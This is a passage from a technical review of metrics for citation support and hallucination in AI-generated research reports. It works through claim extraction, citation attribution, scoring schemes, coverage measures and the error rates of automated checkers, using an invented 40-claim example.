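For long texts, smaller units matched human scores slightly better. Liu and colleagues used TriQua to score 157 biographies in two ways, either counting each qualifier separately or passing or failing each full claim. Scores from separate counting differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 9 to 10 points for full claims. The human scores were based on atomic facts, which probably favours separate counting. Neither test used long sentences from scientific reports, so the best unit for those is still uncertain.

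### How much the extractor changes the score

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues found the largest differences. They ran three extractors on the same answers to 300 patient questions from an online forum. Doctors had written the answers, and a language model had expanded them. The researchers then checked each extractor's claims in the same ways. The table gives the average number of claims per answer and the share that passed each check.

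| Extractor | Claims per answer | GPT-4o's own knowledge | Medical texts | The doctor's original reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% | 81% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% | 93% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% | 94% |

Switching the claim extractor changed the score by 50 percentage points when GPT-4o was the checker. Many of FActScore's claims were impossible to verify, such as "I spoke to your doctor". Two annotators examined the claims from three of the answers and considered 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10.

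A different weakness of VeriScore's high score is that the average leaves out 44 of the 300 answers, in which VeriScore found no claims to check. It also found no claims in more than half of a second set of answers, written by ordinary internet users.

The gap between extractors was much smaller when the evidence was the doctor's original reply, partly because that reply also contains remarks like "I spoke to your doctor". Scientific reports contain few such remarks, so the choice of extractor probably matters less for them than the 50-point gap suggests. But it can still greatly change the number of claims in the denominator. Liu and colleagues report that RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore 10,686 from the same 200 answers on varied subjects.

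### Which citation belongs to which claim?

When an extractor splits a sentence into claims, each claim usually inherits all of the sentence's citations, including any that do not support it. For example, if a sentence reports headache days from trial A and school days from trial B and ends with "[A, B]", both claims inherit both citations, but only one trial supports each claim. Leaving the sentence whole does not solve the problem if the checker checks it against one source at a time, because neither trial alone supports the whole sentence.

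Matching claims to citations requires a rule for sentences that have no citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which compares 14 models, uses a parser, a program that follows fixed rules. It involves no language model and gives the same result every time. The parser recognises several citation formats, including numbered references and web links, and divides the text into sentences. It then applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it.

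Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for deep research reports, have a language model infer which citation a sentence inherits. The model identifies the earlier sentences that a sentence depends on for its meaning. If *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, then the citations to check are:

*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*k*), for every *k* in *R*(*s*)

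A sentence with no citation of its own can therefore inherit one from a previous paragraph or section. The table shows both rules applied to a short passage about drug Q, assuming that the parser treats the sentences leading up to each citation as one passage and that the language model makes no mistakes.

| Sentence | Parser | Inference (DEER) |
|---|---|---|
| "Trial A gave Q to adults with migraine." | A | None |
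| "Headache days fell from eight to six a month [A]." | A | A |
| "That is a cut of a quarter." | B | A |
| "Among adolescents, missed school days fell by a third [B]." | B | B |
| "Q is unsafe in pregnancy." | None | None |

The parser matches the third sentence to the wrong trial, so the sentence will fail the check even though it is correct. The inference method matches the third sentence correctly but finds no source for the first, because it only searches earlier text for citations.

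Han and colleagues tested their method on 131 uncited claims for which people had identified the right source. They compared it with a simpler rule, similar to the one Patel and colleagues use, that collects every citation within a set distance of the claim. About 71% of the citations the model chose were correct, and it found 74% of the correct ones. With a window of five sentences, 68% of the citations the rule collected were correct and it found 80% of the correct ones, so the model was only slightly more precise and missed more. With a window of 15 sentences, the rule found 93% of the correct citations, but only 56% of those it collected were correct.

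The 131 claims also included only those that the model had already classified as having a source elsewhere in the report. The model often misclassifies claims, with F1 scores of about 65 to 69 for sorting them into types. The extractors also missed roughly one in ten of the claims that people had listed, so those claims were never classified.

### What happens to claims without a source?

Some claims have no citation under any rule. Han and colleagues sort all claims into six types, which separates the harmless cases from the worrying ones:

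- A: the sentence has its own citation.
- B: the source appears earlier in the same section.
- C: the source appears in an earlier section.
- D: the claim repeats earlier material, as in a conclusion.
- E: the claim needs no citation, for example because it is general knowledge.
- F: the claim needs evidence, but the report gives no source.

DEER checks only claims of types A to C. "Q is unsafe in pregnancy" would be type F, so DEER would not check it, and it would not affect the share of checked claims that pass. It would lower a separate score, Evidence Coverage, which is the share of all claims that are types A to C. Claims of types D and E also lower that score, so a report can lose points for having a long conclusion.

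There are three main ways to count uncited claims. Suppose a report has ten claims. Eight have citations, which support six of the eight. One of the two uncited claims has support somewhere in the retrieved documents.

- If the evaluator ignores uncited claims, two of eight are unsupported, a rate of 25%.
- If uncited claims count as failures, four of ten are unsupported, a rate of 40%.
- If the evaluator checks the uncited claims against everything retrieved, three of ten are unsupported, a rate of 30%.

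Onweller and colleagues take the first approach and score only pairs of a sentence and a citation, leaving out uncited claims. A system could therefore improve its score by removing the citations from its weakest claims. Counting uncited claims as failures prevents that, but it penalises textbook statements such as "Migraine is a common disorder" unless the extractor discards them first.

Checking uncited claims against a larger body of evidence avoids both problems but costs more. Huang and colleagues check every sentence, cited or not, against the wider literature. With GPT-4.1, this cost about $1.16 per sentence at December 2025 prices, or $0.21 per sentence when the checker handled ten related sentences together. Han and colleagues, who check claims only against the report's own sources, spent about $0.95 per thousand claims with a smaller model.

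## Which metrics are reported, and how are they computed?

After a checker gives each claim a verdict, researchers combine the verdicts into a score. Papers often use the same name for different calculations, and "hallucination rate" has more meanings than most. To show how much the scores can differ, this section uses an invented report with 40 claims, of which 30 have one citation each and 10 have none.

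| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Cited, and the source fully supports the claim | 24 |
| Cited, but the claim overstates the source | 3 |
| Cited, but the source does not address the claim | 2 |
| Cited, but the source contradicts the claim | 1 |
| Uncited, but something the system retrieved supports the claim | 6 |
| Uncited, and nothing the system retrieved supports the claim | 4 |

Assume that no other retrieved document supports the six cited claims that failed, and that none contradicts an uncited claim.

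### Many hallucination rates for one report

| Claims that count as hallucinated | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, out of all claims | 1/40 | 2.5% |
| Not addressed or contradicted by the cited source, out of cited claims | 3/30 | 10% |
| Not fully supported by the cited source, out of cited claims | 6/30 | 20% |
| Not fully supported by anything retrieved, out of all claims | 10/40 | 25% |
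| Not fully supported by their own citation, out of all claims | 16/40 | 40% |

The 2.5% figure is the contradiction rate, the number of contradicted claims divided by the number checked. The other four are unsupported rates. They differ in whether they include uncited claims, what evidence can support a claim, and whether overstated claims count as unsupported. A developer could correctly report 2.5% and a critic 40%.

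Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, had three language models write reports on data from two phones, then labelled 612 claims by hand. Their hallucination rate counts unsupported and contradicted claims, and a separate overclaim rate counts overstated ones. By these definitions, the invented report would have a hallucination rate of 17.5% (7 of 40) and an overclaim rate of 7.5% if the evidence pool is everything retrieved.

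*BIOGEN* (2025), which describes a system for interpreting gene activity in drug-resistant bacteria, defines the hallucination rate as the share of interpretations without a verifiable identifier, such as the DOI of a paper. If all 30 citations in the invented report have an identifier, its rate is 25%. Checking the claims against everything retrieved gives the same rate but counts different claims. The *BIOGEN* rate counts all ten uncited claims, even though the retrieved documents support six of them, and misses all six failed citations.

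### Citation recall and citation precision

The most common pair of metrics comes from ALCE, a benchmark from Princeton University. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the metrics to replace human checking, which was expensive and hard to repeat. ALCE treats each sentence as a statement and uses a natural language inference model, a program that decides whether one text implies another. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *D*, φ(*D*, *s*) is 1 if those passages, joined together, imply the statement, and 0 if they do not.

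- **Citation recall** is the average over all statements of a score that is 1 if *s* has at least one citation and φ(*D*, *s*) = 1, and otherwise 0.
- **Citation precision** is the average over all citations of a score that is 1 if φ(*D*, *s*) = 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0. A citation *d* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone, φ(*d*, *s*) = 0, and the other citations support it without *d*, φ(*D* without *d*, *s*) = 1.

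In the invented report, citation recall is 24/40, or 60%, and citation precision is 24/30, or 80%. Citation recall is 100% minus the 40% rate in the table above. Recall usually means the share of relevant things that a system found, but citation recall does not measure whether the report left anything out.

The definition of an irrelevant citation matters when a statement has several sources. For example, a report might say "Q reduced headache days in adults and missed school days in adolescents [A, B, M]", where A and B are trials and M is a general review of migraine that never mentions drug Q. The two trials together support the sentence, so its citation recall is 1. Both trials are relevant because removing either would leave half the sentence unsupported. M is irrelevant because the sentence is still fully supported without it, so the sentence's citation precision is two-thirds.

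Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise redundant citations, because people often cite several sources for an important claim. If sources A and B each support the whole sentence, both count. But if A supports all of it and B only half, B counts as irrelevant, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. If the citations together don't fully support the sentence, they all score 0, even those that support part of it.

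Later evaluations changed these rules but kept the names. Hwang and colleagues require full support for citation recall but accept partial support for citation precision. If their checker treats the three overstated claims as partially supported, citation precision in the invented report rises from 80% to 90%. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which describes a shared evaluation of report-writing systems, is stricter than ALCE. It counts a sentence as supported only if each cited document fully supports it on its own, so the sentence about both trials would not count as supported.

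### Scores that give partial credit

A yes-or-no verdict treats a slight exaggeration and an invented finding alike. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, instead score each pair of a claim and a cited source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. If a report has *m* pairs with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, then:

- Average support score = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₘ) / *m*
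- Strong support rate = (number of pairs that score 1) / *m*

The invented report has 24 pairs that score 1, three that score 0 and three that score −1. Its average support score is therefore 21/30, or 0.70, and its strong support rate is 0.80. Uncited claims form no pairs, so they affect neither metric.

The average support score is hard to interpret alone, because a score of 0 could mean that every source gives partial support or that half give full support and half give none. The score is the share of sources that give full support minus the share that give none, so subtracting it from the strong support rate gives the share with no support. Fan and colleagues scored 100 reports from each of four commercial deep research systems, with GPT-4o as the checker. The table adds the shares with partial support and no support, calculated from their figures to within about a percentage point. The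 reports date from 2025, so the figures do not describe current products.

| System | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 0.42 |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.46 |

A different system comes first on each metric. OpenAI's system has the highest strong support rate, Qwen's has the highest average score, and Gemini's has the lowest share of citations with no support, less than half of OpenAI's share. Fan and colleagues describe OpenAI's and Qwen's systems as the most evidence-grounded of the four, but a reader mainly concerned with citations that offer no support would prefer Gemini's.

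Other schemes assign credit differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses citation scores to train a research agent, gives a partially supported claim half credit for citation recall. An uncited claim gets full credit if it needs no citation, as with a transition or a summary, and no credit otherwise. If all ten uncited claims in the invented report needed citations, its citation recall would be 25.5/40, or 64%.

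*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explores a collection of documents and writes cited reports about what it finds. The paper adapts Fan and colleagues' method into a single factuality score. A supported claim earns 1, a partially supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.3, one whose sources the checker cannot open 0.25, and an unsupported one 0. The invented report scores 28.5/40, or 71%. Jia and colleagues give uncited claims some credit because a missing citation is not evidence against a claim. But a report could raise its score by deleting its worst citations, as it could when evaluators ignore uncited claims. Deleting the citations on the invented report's three unsupported claims would raise its score to 73.5%.

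The schemes also treat multiple citations differently. For the sentence citing trials A and B and review M, Fan and colleagues would score the three pairs 0, 0 and −1, an average of −0.33. Jia and colleagues take the best score among a claim's sources, so the sentence would count as partially supported and earn 0.5. Under ALCE, it would have a citation recall of 1.

### Numeric groundedness

Jia and colleagues also measure numeric groundedness, which is whether the numbers in a report appear in its sources. A rule-based program, without a language model, finds each number in the report and converts it to a standard form, so "$1.5M" becomes 1500000. It then looks for the same value in the sources, starting with those cited in the same sentence, list item or table row as the number. Each number's weight depends on where the program finds the match.

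| Where the program finds the number | Weight |
|---|---|
| In a source that the sentence cites | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section; the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report; the sentence has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section of the report, or in the system's research history | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section; the sentence cites something else | 0.4 |
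| In a source cited elsewhere in the report; the sentence cites something else | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, because the program cannot open the cited sources | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, although it can open them, or because the report has no relevant citation | 0 |

If a report contains *n* numbers with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, its numeric groundedness is (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*. Suppose the invented report contains 20 numbers. Fourteen appear in the source that their sentence cites, so each has weight 1.0. Two are in uncited sentences but appear in a source cited elsewhere in the section, so each has weight 0.8. One is missing from the source its sentence cites but appears in another source cited in the section, so it has weight 0.4. The other three appear in none of the section's sources and have weight 0. The score is (14 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.80.

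This check takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it matches values without regard to their meaning. Jia and colleagues give the example of a report that cites a source for 15% revenue growth when the source describes 15% user growth. The check would also miss the error in "Q cut headache days by 6 a month [A]", because the number 6 appears in trial A. It may also reject a correct calculation. If trial A gives only the figures 8 and 6, a sentence reporting a 25% fall is right, but the program will not find 25% in the source.

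Jia and colleagues included the weight for earlier sections so that a report could repeat a figure without citing it again. But it also lets an invented figure score 0.5 when a later section repeats it, even though the figure scored 0 when it first appeared. Numeric groundedness is therefore most useful alongside a check of the whole claim, which is how Jia and colleagues use it.

### Why support rates favour short reports

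All the support metrics above cover only the claims a report contains, so a model can improve its score by leaving out uncertain claims. If the invented report kept only 10 of its safest claims, 9 of them supported, its unsupported rate would fall from 25% to 10%, but the reader would get 9 supported claims instead of 30.

Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this strategy by using the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing that passage. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers covered too little to score well on correctness. In a less artificial experiment with ChatGPT, choosing the answer with the best citation recall from four attempts raised average citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the share of expected short answers included in the response stayed at about 40%.

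One response is to combine the support rate with a target for the number of supported claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, do this with a metric called F1 at *K*, which they took from SAFE. If a response has *N* claims and *S* of them are supported, then:

- Precision: *P* = *S* / *N*
- Recall at *K*: *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
- F1 at *K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0

*K* is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall. Supported claims beyond *K* don't raise recall, though they can raise precision. The harmonic mean in the last line is low if either precision or recall is low, so a high score requires both accuracy and enough content. VeriScore is the average of F1 at *K* over all of a model's responses in a subject area.

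With *K* = 50 and everything retrieved as the evidence pool, the hypothetical report has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and a score of 0.67. The ten-claim version has a precision of 0.90, but a recall of only 0.18 and a score of 0.30. The longer report scores much higher here, but it would not with every *K*.

| *K* | 30 of 40 claims supported | 9 of 10 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
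| 11 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that their program extracted from the responses of all the models they tested. *K* ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The median depends on what those models wrote and is not directly connected to what a reader needs. Adding wordier models to the comparison can raise *K* and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers have not changed. An extractor that splits sentences more finely will also raise *K*.

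Response length can have a large effect on scores. An early version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per response and had an average VeriScore of 56.0, while a later version wrote about 9 and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter responses. They acknowledge that the metric favours long answers and that this is debatable, because later facts in a long response tend to be less accurate.

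F1 at *K* can rise when a report adds claims that are mostly unsupported. When *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*N* + *K*). Suppose the invented report gains ten claims, only four of them supported. Its precision falls from 75% to 68%, but with *K* = 50 its score rises from 0.67 to 0.68.

Other papers set *K* differently or drop it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is usually lower, so its scores are not on the same scale as Song and colleagues', although both papers call the metric VeriScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops *K* because the median is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain, and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the task supplies a list of claims that the text must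 include, so *K* can be the length of that list. This avoids choosing *K* arbitrarily, but someone who asks for a literature review can rarely supply such a list.

### CiteVal

Abu Ahmad and colleagues applied the same idea to references in SciFactCheck. If a model lists *n* references for a prompt and *v* of them exist, their metric, CiteVal, is:

- Precision: *P* = *v* / *n*
- Recall at *M*: *R* = min(*v* / *M*, 1)
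- CiteVal = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*M* is 5, the median number of references across all prompts and models. A model that lists four references, three of them real, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and a CiteVal of 0.67. A model that lists just one reference, which is real, has a CiteVal of 0.33. Each model's score is the average over its prompts.

CiteVal's target is similarly arbitrary, since a scientific concept doesn't inherently call for five references. CiteVal checks only that references exist, so the invented report would score 1 if it cited at least five different works, all of them real.

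### Measures of coverage

A more direct way to prevent short reports from scoring too well is to list the points a good report should contain and count how many appear. The main difficulty is deciding which points to list.

Hwang and colleagues measure answer recall, the share of necessary points that a report covers. For each question in ScholarQA-CS2, language models propose points that a correct answer must include, and a program merges the proposals into one list. Hwang and colleagues also measure answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. They added this measure because they found that deep research systems strayed off topic more often than they hallucinated outright.

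The benchmark's final score is the plain average of answer recall, answer relevance, citation recall and citation precision, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose the invented report covers half of the necessary points, every paragraph is relevant, citation recall is 60% and citation precision is 90%. Its score is 75%. A report with the same relevance and citation precision would get the same score if it covered 90% of the points but left most of its claims uncited, with a citation recall of 20%.

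In the RAGTIME evaluation, human assessors write the list of nuggets, which are pairs of a question and an answer. They first identify the questions that a good report should answer for the person who requested it, then select relevant facts and rewrite the important parts as nuggets. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses such lists to report nugget recall, the share of nuggets that a report covers. It reports citation support and the share of sentences that mention a nugget separately, so readers can see whether a system gained coverage by writing more or by choosing better content.

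Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract the list automatically from documents retrieved for the question. They also weight the facts, because a report that omits a drug's side effects is worse than one that omits the number of hospitals in the trial. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings combine into a weight. If fact *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *y*ₖ is 1 when the report covers it and 0 when it does not, then:

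Weighted recall = Σ *w*ₖ*y*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Suppose the list for drug Q has five facts: the fall in headache days (weight 1), the side effects (1), the length of the trial (0.5), the number of hospitals (0.25) and the month it began (0.25). A report that omits only the side effects covers 80% of the facts, but its weighted recall is 2/3, or 67%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models that answered from memory and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. But on LongFact, three of the six had higher recall than precision, and the model with the highest recall (44.4%) had the lowest precision (28.6%) and wrote the longest answers. Recall is measured against a list of facts taken from whatever the search retrieved, so a model gets no credit for an important fact that the search missed.

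Coverage also depends on how strictly the checker matches facts. The instructions in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) require a match in scope, certainty, specificity and comparison group. Under this rule, "Drug Q helps people with migraine" would not cover the finding that drug Q reduced headache days in adults more than drug R did.

A coverage score can also measure how many of the required sources a report cites. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests small models that run on a user's own device, notes that a system can support its claims well while citing the wrong papers. It therefore multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of required sources cited, and calls the result trustworthy coverage. A report with 90% of its claims supported and 3 of 10 required sources would score 0.27, while one with 75% and 7 of 10 would score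 about 0.53. The product penalises a report that does badly on either part, but the score alone does not show which part was weak.

A report can include every required fact and still lack valid citations. In the public phone case studied by Das and colleagues, all three models included all 27 required facts. But for Gemini, valid citations made up only 89% of those required, for Qwen they made up 77%, and Llama had none.

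### Pooling claims or averaging over reports

Most evaluations cover many reports and have to combine their results. If report *i* has *n*ᵢ claims, of which *u*ᵢ are unsupported, there are two common ways to do this for a set of *m* reports:

- Pooled rate = Σ *u*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ
- Average of report rates = (1/*m*) Σ (*u*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

The pooled rate gives long reports more weight than the average does, because the average weights all reports equally. The average is therefore higher when short reports do worse. The 40-claim report has 10 unsupported claims and the ten-claim version has 1, so the longer report does worse and the pooled rate is higher (22% against 17.5%).

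The phone reports show how much this can matter. Das and colleagues pool the claims from each model's two reports, one on a case with plenty of facts to report and one on a stress test with none. Because the stress test had no reportable facts, the reports on it were short and most of their claims were unsupported. The last column of the table is calculated from Das and colleagues' counts.

| Model | First case | Stress test | Pooled | Average |
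|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 202 (13%) | 21 of 25 (84%) | 21% | 48% |
| Gemini | 46 of 203 (23%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 27% | 49% |
| Llama | 56 of 142 (39%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 41% | 70% |

Qwen's lead over Gemini is almost seven percentage points when the claims are pooled and less than one when the reports are averaged. The researchers excluded 17 of the 20 claims in Llama's short report as having no factual content, so Llama's average depends heavily on the remaining three. Neither column ranks the models reliably, because there are only two reports per model.

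Whether to use the pooled rate or the average over questions depends on the purpose. The pooled rate is the chance that a claim picked at random from the whole collection is unsupported. The average is the rate a user can expect in a single report, if the test questions resemble the user's own. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about African businesses, reports both but uses the average as its main figure so that a few long answers cannot dominate it.

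*Wyvern* (2026) pools all the citations in a report to calculate citation precision, while Hwang and colleagues calculate precision for each claim and then average over claims. Suppose one claim has five citations, only one of which supports it, and another has one citation, which supports it. Pooling gives a precision of 2/6, or 33%, and averaging over claims gives 60%.

A third approach counts the outputs that contain at least one hallucination. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, calls this hallucination frequency. The measure suits a setting in which one invented precedent could ruin a court filing, but it rises with the length of the report. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of ten-claim reports and 33% of 40-claim reports would contain an unsupported claim. The frequency is also the same whether a run contains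 one type of hallucination or ten, so *LexAgentHallu* reports a density as well, which is the share of applicable hallucination types that occur in each run.

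## How often is the automated checker wrong?

A checker can reject a claim that the evidence supports, or accept one that it does not. Researchers measure how often each error happens by comparing the checker's verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts from people. Recall on supported claims (*r*) is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. Specificity (*s*) is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Both figures are needed to judge a checker, because one that accepted everything would have perfect recall and a specificity of zero.

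### Kinds of checker

Entailment models, such as the one behind ALCE's citation metrics, are small programs that researchers train on pairs of short texts. People have labelled each pair by whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a report, researchers give the model a source passage as the first text and a claim from the report as the second. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that one of these models filtered errors out of machine-written biographies about as well as a large language model did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

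Small attribution models perform the same check, but their training examples are closer to the real task because they pair claims from generated text with the passages that should support them. AttrScore, one such model, has three billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor.

The third option is to prompt a general language model with the claim, the evidence and a definition of support. This needs no training, but the verdict depends on the information the model is given. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three language models rated how verifiable the citations were in answers about rare diseases. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance (−0.09, where perfect agreement is 1), because they judged how well referenced a text looked. Agreement rose to 0.89 when the researchers supplied data on the actual citations.

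In 2026, several companies released another kind of model, the decision model, which answers a closed question with a probability instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that five of these models lead LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, the average of *r* and *s*, and guessing scores 50%. The best published average in November 2026 was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's company matched it with its product GauntletScore, which combines three models.

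The leading checkers do much worse on ExpertQA, a part of the benchmark built from specialists' questions, where they score 59–61%. The checker GauntletScore accepted 60.5% of the supported claims there and flagged 59.5% of the unsupported ones. People had labelled 731 of the 3,702 claims (20%) unsupported. At those rates, GauntletScore would have flagged about 43% of all the claims, and only about a quarter of its flags would have been correct.

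### Five checkers on scientific answers

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of checker changes the unsupported rate. Four open models answered questions that call for evidence from several papers, with OpenScholar's published prompts, with PaperQA2's, and with neither. The study held the retrieved passages fixed, so it covers errors in writing but not in searching. Five checkers then judged whether each cited passage supported its sentence.

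The unsupported rate ranged from about 3% with AttrScore to about 18% with DeBERTa, an entailment model. Part of that range comes from differences in the text being checked, because the 3% is for models using neither pipeline, and both pipelines had unsupported rates a few points higher with every checker. But the gap was nearly as wide when the checkers judged the same 300 citations. AttrScore flagged 4.3% of them, GPT-4o 6.7% and DeBERTa 17.7%.

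To find out which checkers are reliable, the researchers ran all five on 208 claims from SciFact, 137 supported and 71 contradicted. RAGAS, in the table below, is a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-based systems.

| Checker | Recall on supported claims | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 |
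| DeBERTa | 0.25 | 0.97 |

AttrScore accepted 123 of the 137 supported claims but missed 33 of the 71 contradicted ones. DeBERTa missed only two contradicted claims but rejected 103 supported ones. A few of those rejections may have been right, since SciFact labels some overclaims as supported, but that could hardly explain most of them.

The strict checkers are no better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa each give a claim a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a verdict. The chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one is 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa. The margins of error overlap, so the three checkers rank claims about equally well and differ mainly in where the cutoff falls.

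The wording of the prompt can also change the checker's verdicts, so identifying a checker requires giving its prompt as well as its model. On 802 other SciFact claims, AttrScore had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48 with the prompt that Goo and colleagues adopted. With a more standard prompt, the same model had a recall of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.72.

### Do checkers flag the same citations?

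Two checkers could differ in strictness and still agree on the worst citations. To test this, Goo and colleagues compared three checkers' verdicts on the 300 citations. If one checker flags *a* citations, another flags *b*, and both flag *c* of the same ones, then

Agreement on what to flag = 2*c* / (*a* + *b*)

The same formula, applied to the numbers of accepted citations, gives the agreement on what is supported. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's percentages.

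| Checkers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on what to flag | Agreement on what is supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The high figures in the last column are weak evidence that the checkers are reliable. Most citations pass, so two checkers that flagged 13 and 20 citations at random would still score about 0.94 there. Their agreement on what to flag would be only about 0.05. The real checkers agree on what to flag more often than chance would predict, but their agreement is still low.

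The checkers disagree partly because some are stricter than others. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, but their agreement score is low, mainly because DeBERTa also flagged 44 others. With 13 and 53 flags, the score could not have exceeded 0.39. Differences in strictness explain less of the disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o. They flagged similar numbers of citations and could have scored as high as 0.79, but GPT-4o accepted eight of the 13 that AttrScore flagged. These counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for that pair's score runs from 0.08 to 0.50. Even so, Goo and colleagues seem right that no single checker's flags should be trusted without human labels.

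### Correcting the rate for the checker's errors

If a checker's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect on the total. Let π be the true share of unsupported claims. The checker flags a share *s* of those, and wrongly flags a share 1 − *r* of the supported claims, so the observed rate *q* is

*q* = π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *r*)

Solving for π gives

π = (*q* + *r* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

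Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges. They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a checker has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 50 of a report's 1,000 claims are unsupported. It correctly flags 35 of those and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported claims. The observed rate is 13%, and the formula recovers the true 5%:

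(0.13 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.60 = 0.05

This checker overestimates the share of unsupported claims when the true share is below 25% and underestimates it when the true share is above 25%. Good reports are usually below 25%, where false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags.

Checkers with almost the same balanced accuracy can give very different estimates of how many claims are unsupported. On a sample of LLM-AggreFact, one of the decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 89.5% of supported claims and flagged 67.8% of unsupported ones, while a general model accepted 79.7% and flagged 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, but if 5% of a report's claims were unsupported, the decision model would flag about 13% of all claims and the general model about 23%.

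### Why the SciFact error rates do not carry over

Using the SciFact error rates in the formula to correct the rates for the scientific answers gives impossible results. The second column of the table below shows the rate each checker should report if 5% of citations are unsupported. The third shows the rate it should report if none are, which is 1 − *r*, the lowest possible value for these checkers.

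| Checker | Predicted if 5% are unsupported | Predicted if none are | Measured on 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 12% | 10% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 54% | 6.7% |
| DeBERTa | 76% | 75% | 17.7% |

Every measured rate is below the minimum. Solving for π gives about −13% for AttrScore and below −100% for the other two. The checkers must have made far fewer false rejections on the scientific answers than on SciFact. If 5% of the citations in those answers were unsupported, DeBERTa accepted at least 81% of the supported ones, compared with 25% on SciFact.

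One likely reason is that a model writing from a passage tends to stay close to its wording. SciFact claims share few words with their evidence, so a checker has to recognise the same finding in different words. The unsupported claims also differ, because the evidence contradicts all 71 in the SciFact sample, while many in a real report only go beyond what the source says.

Goo and colleagues attribute most of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict checkers rejecting good citations, based on DeBERTa's recall of 0.25. False rejections may well be the main cause, but that recall was measured on SciFact, so it cannot show how many good citations the checkers rejected.

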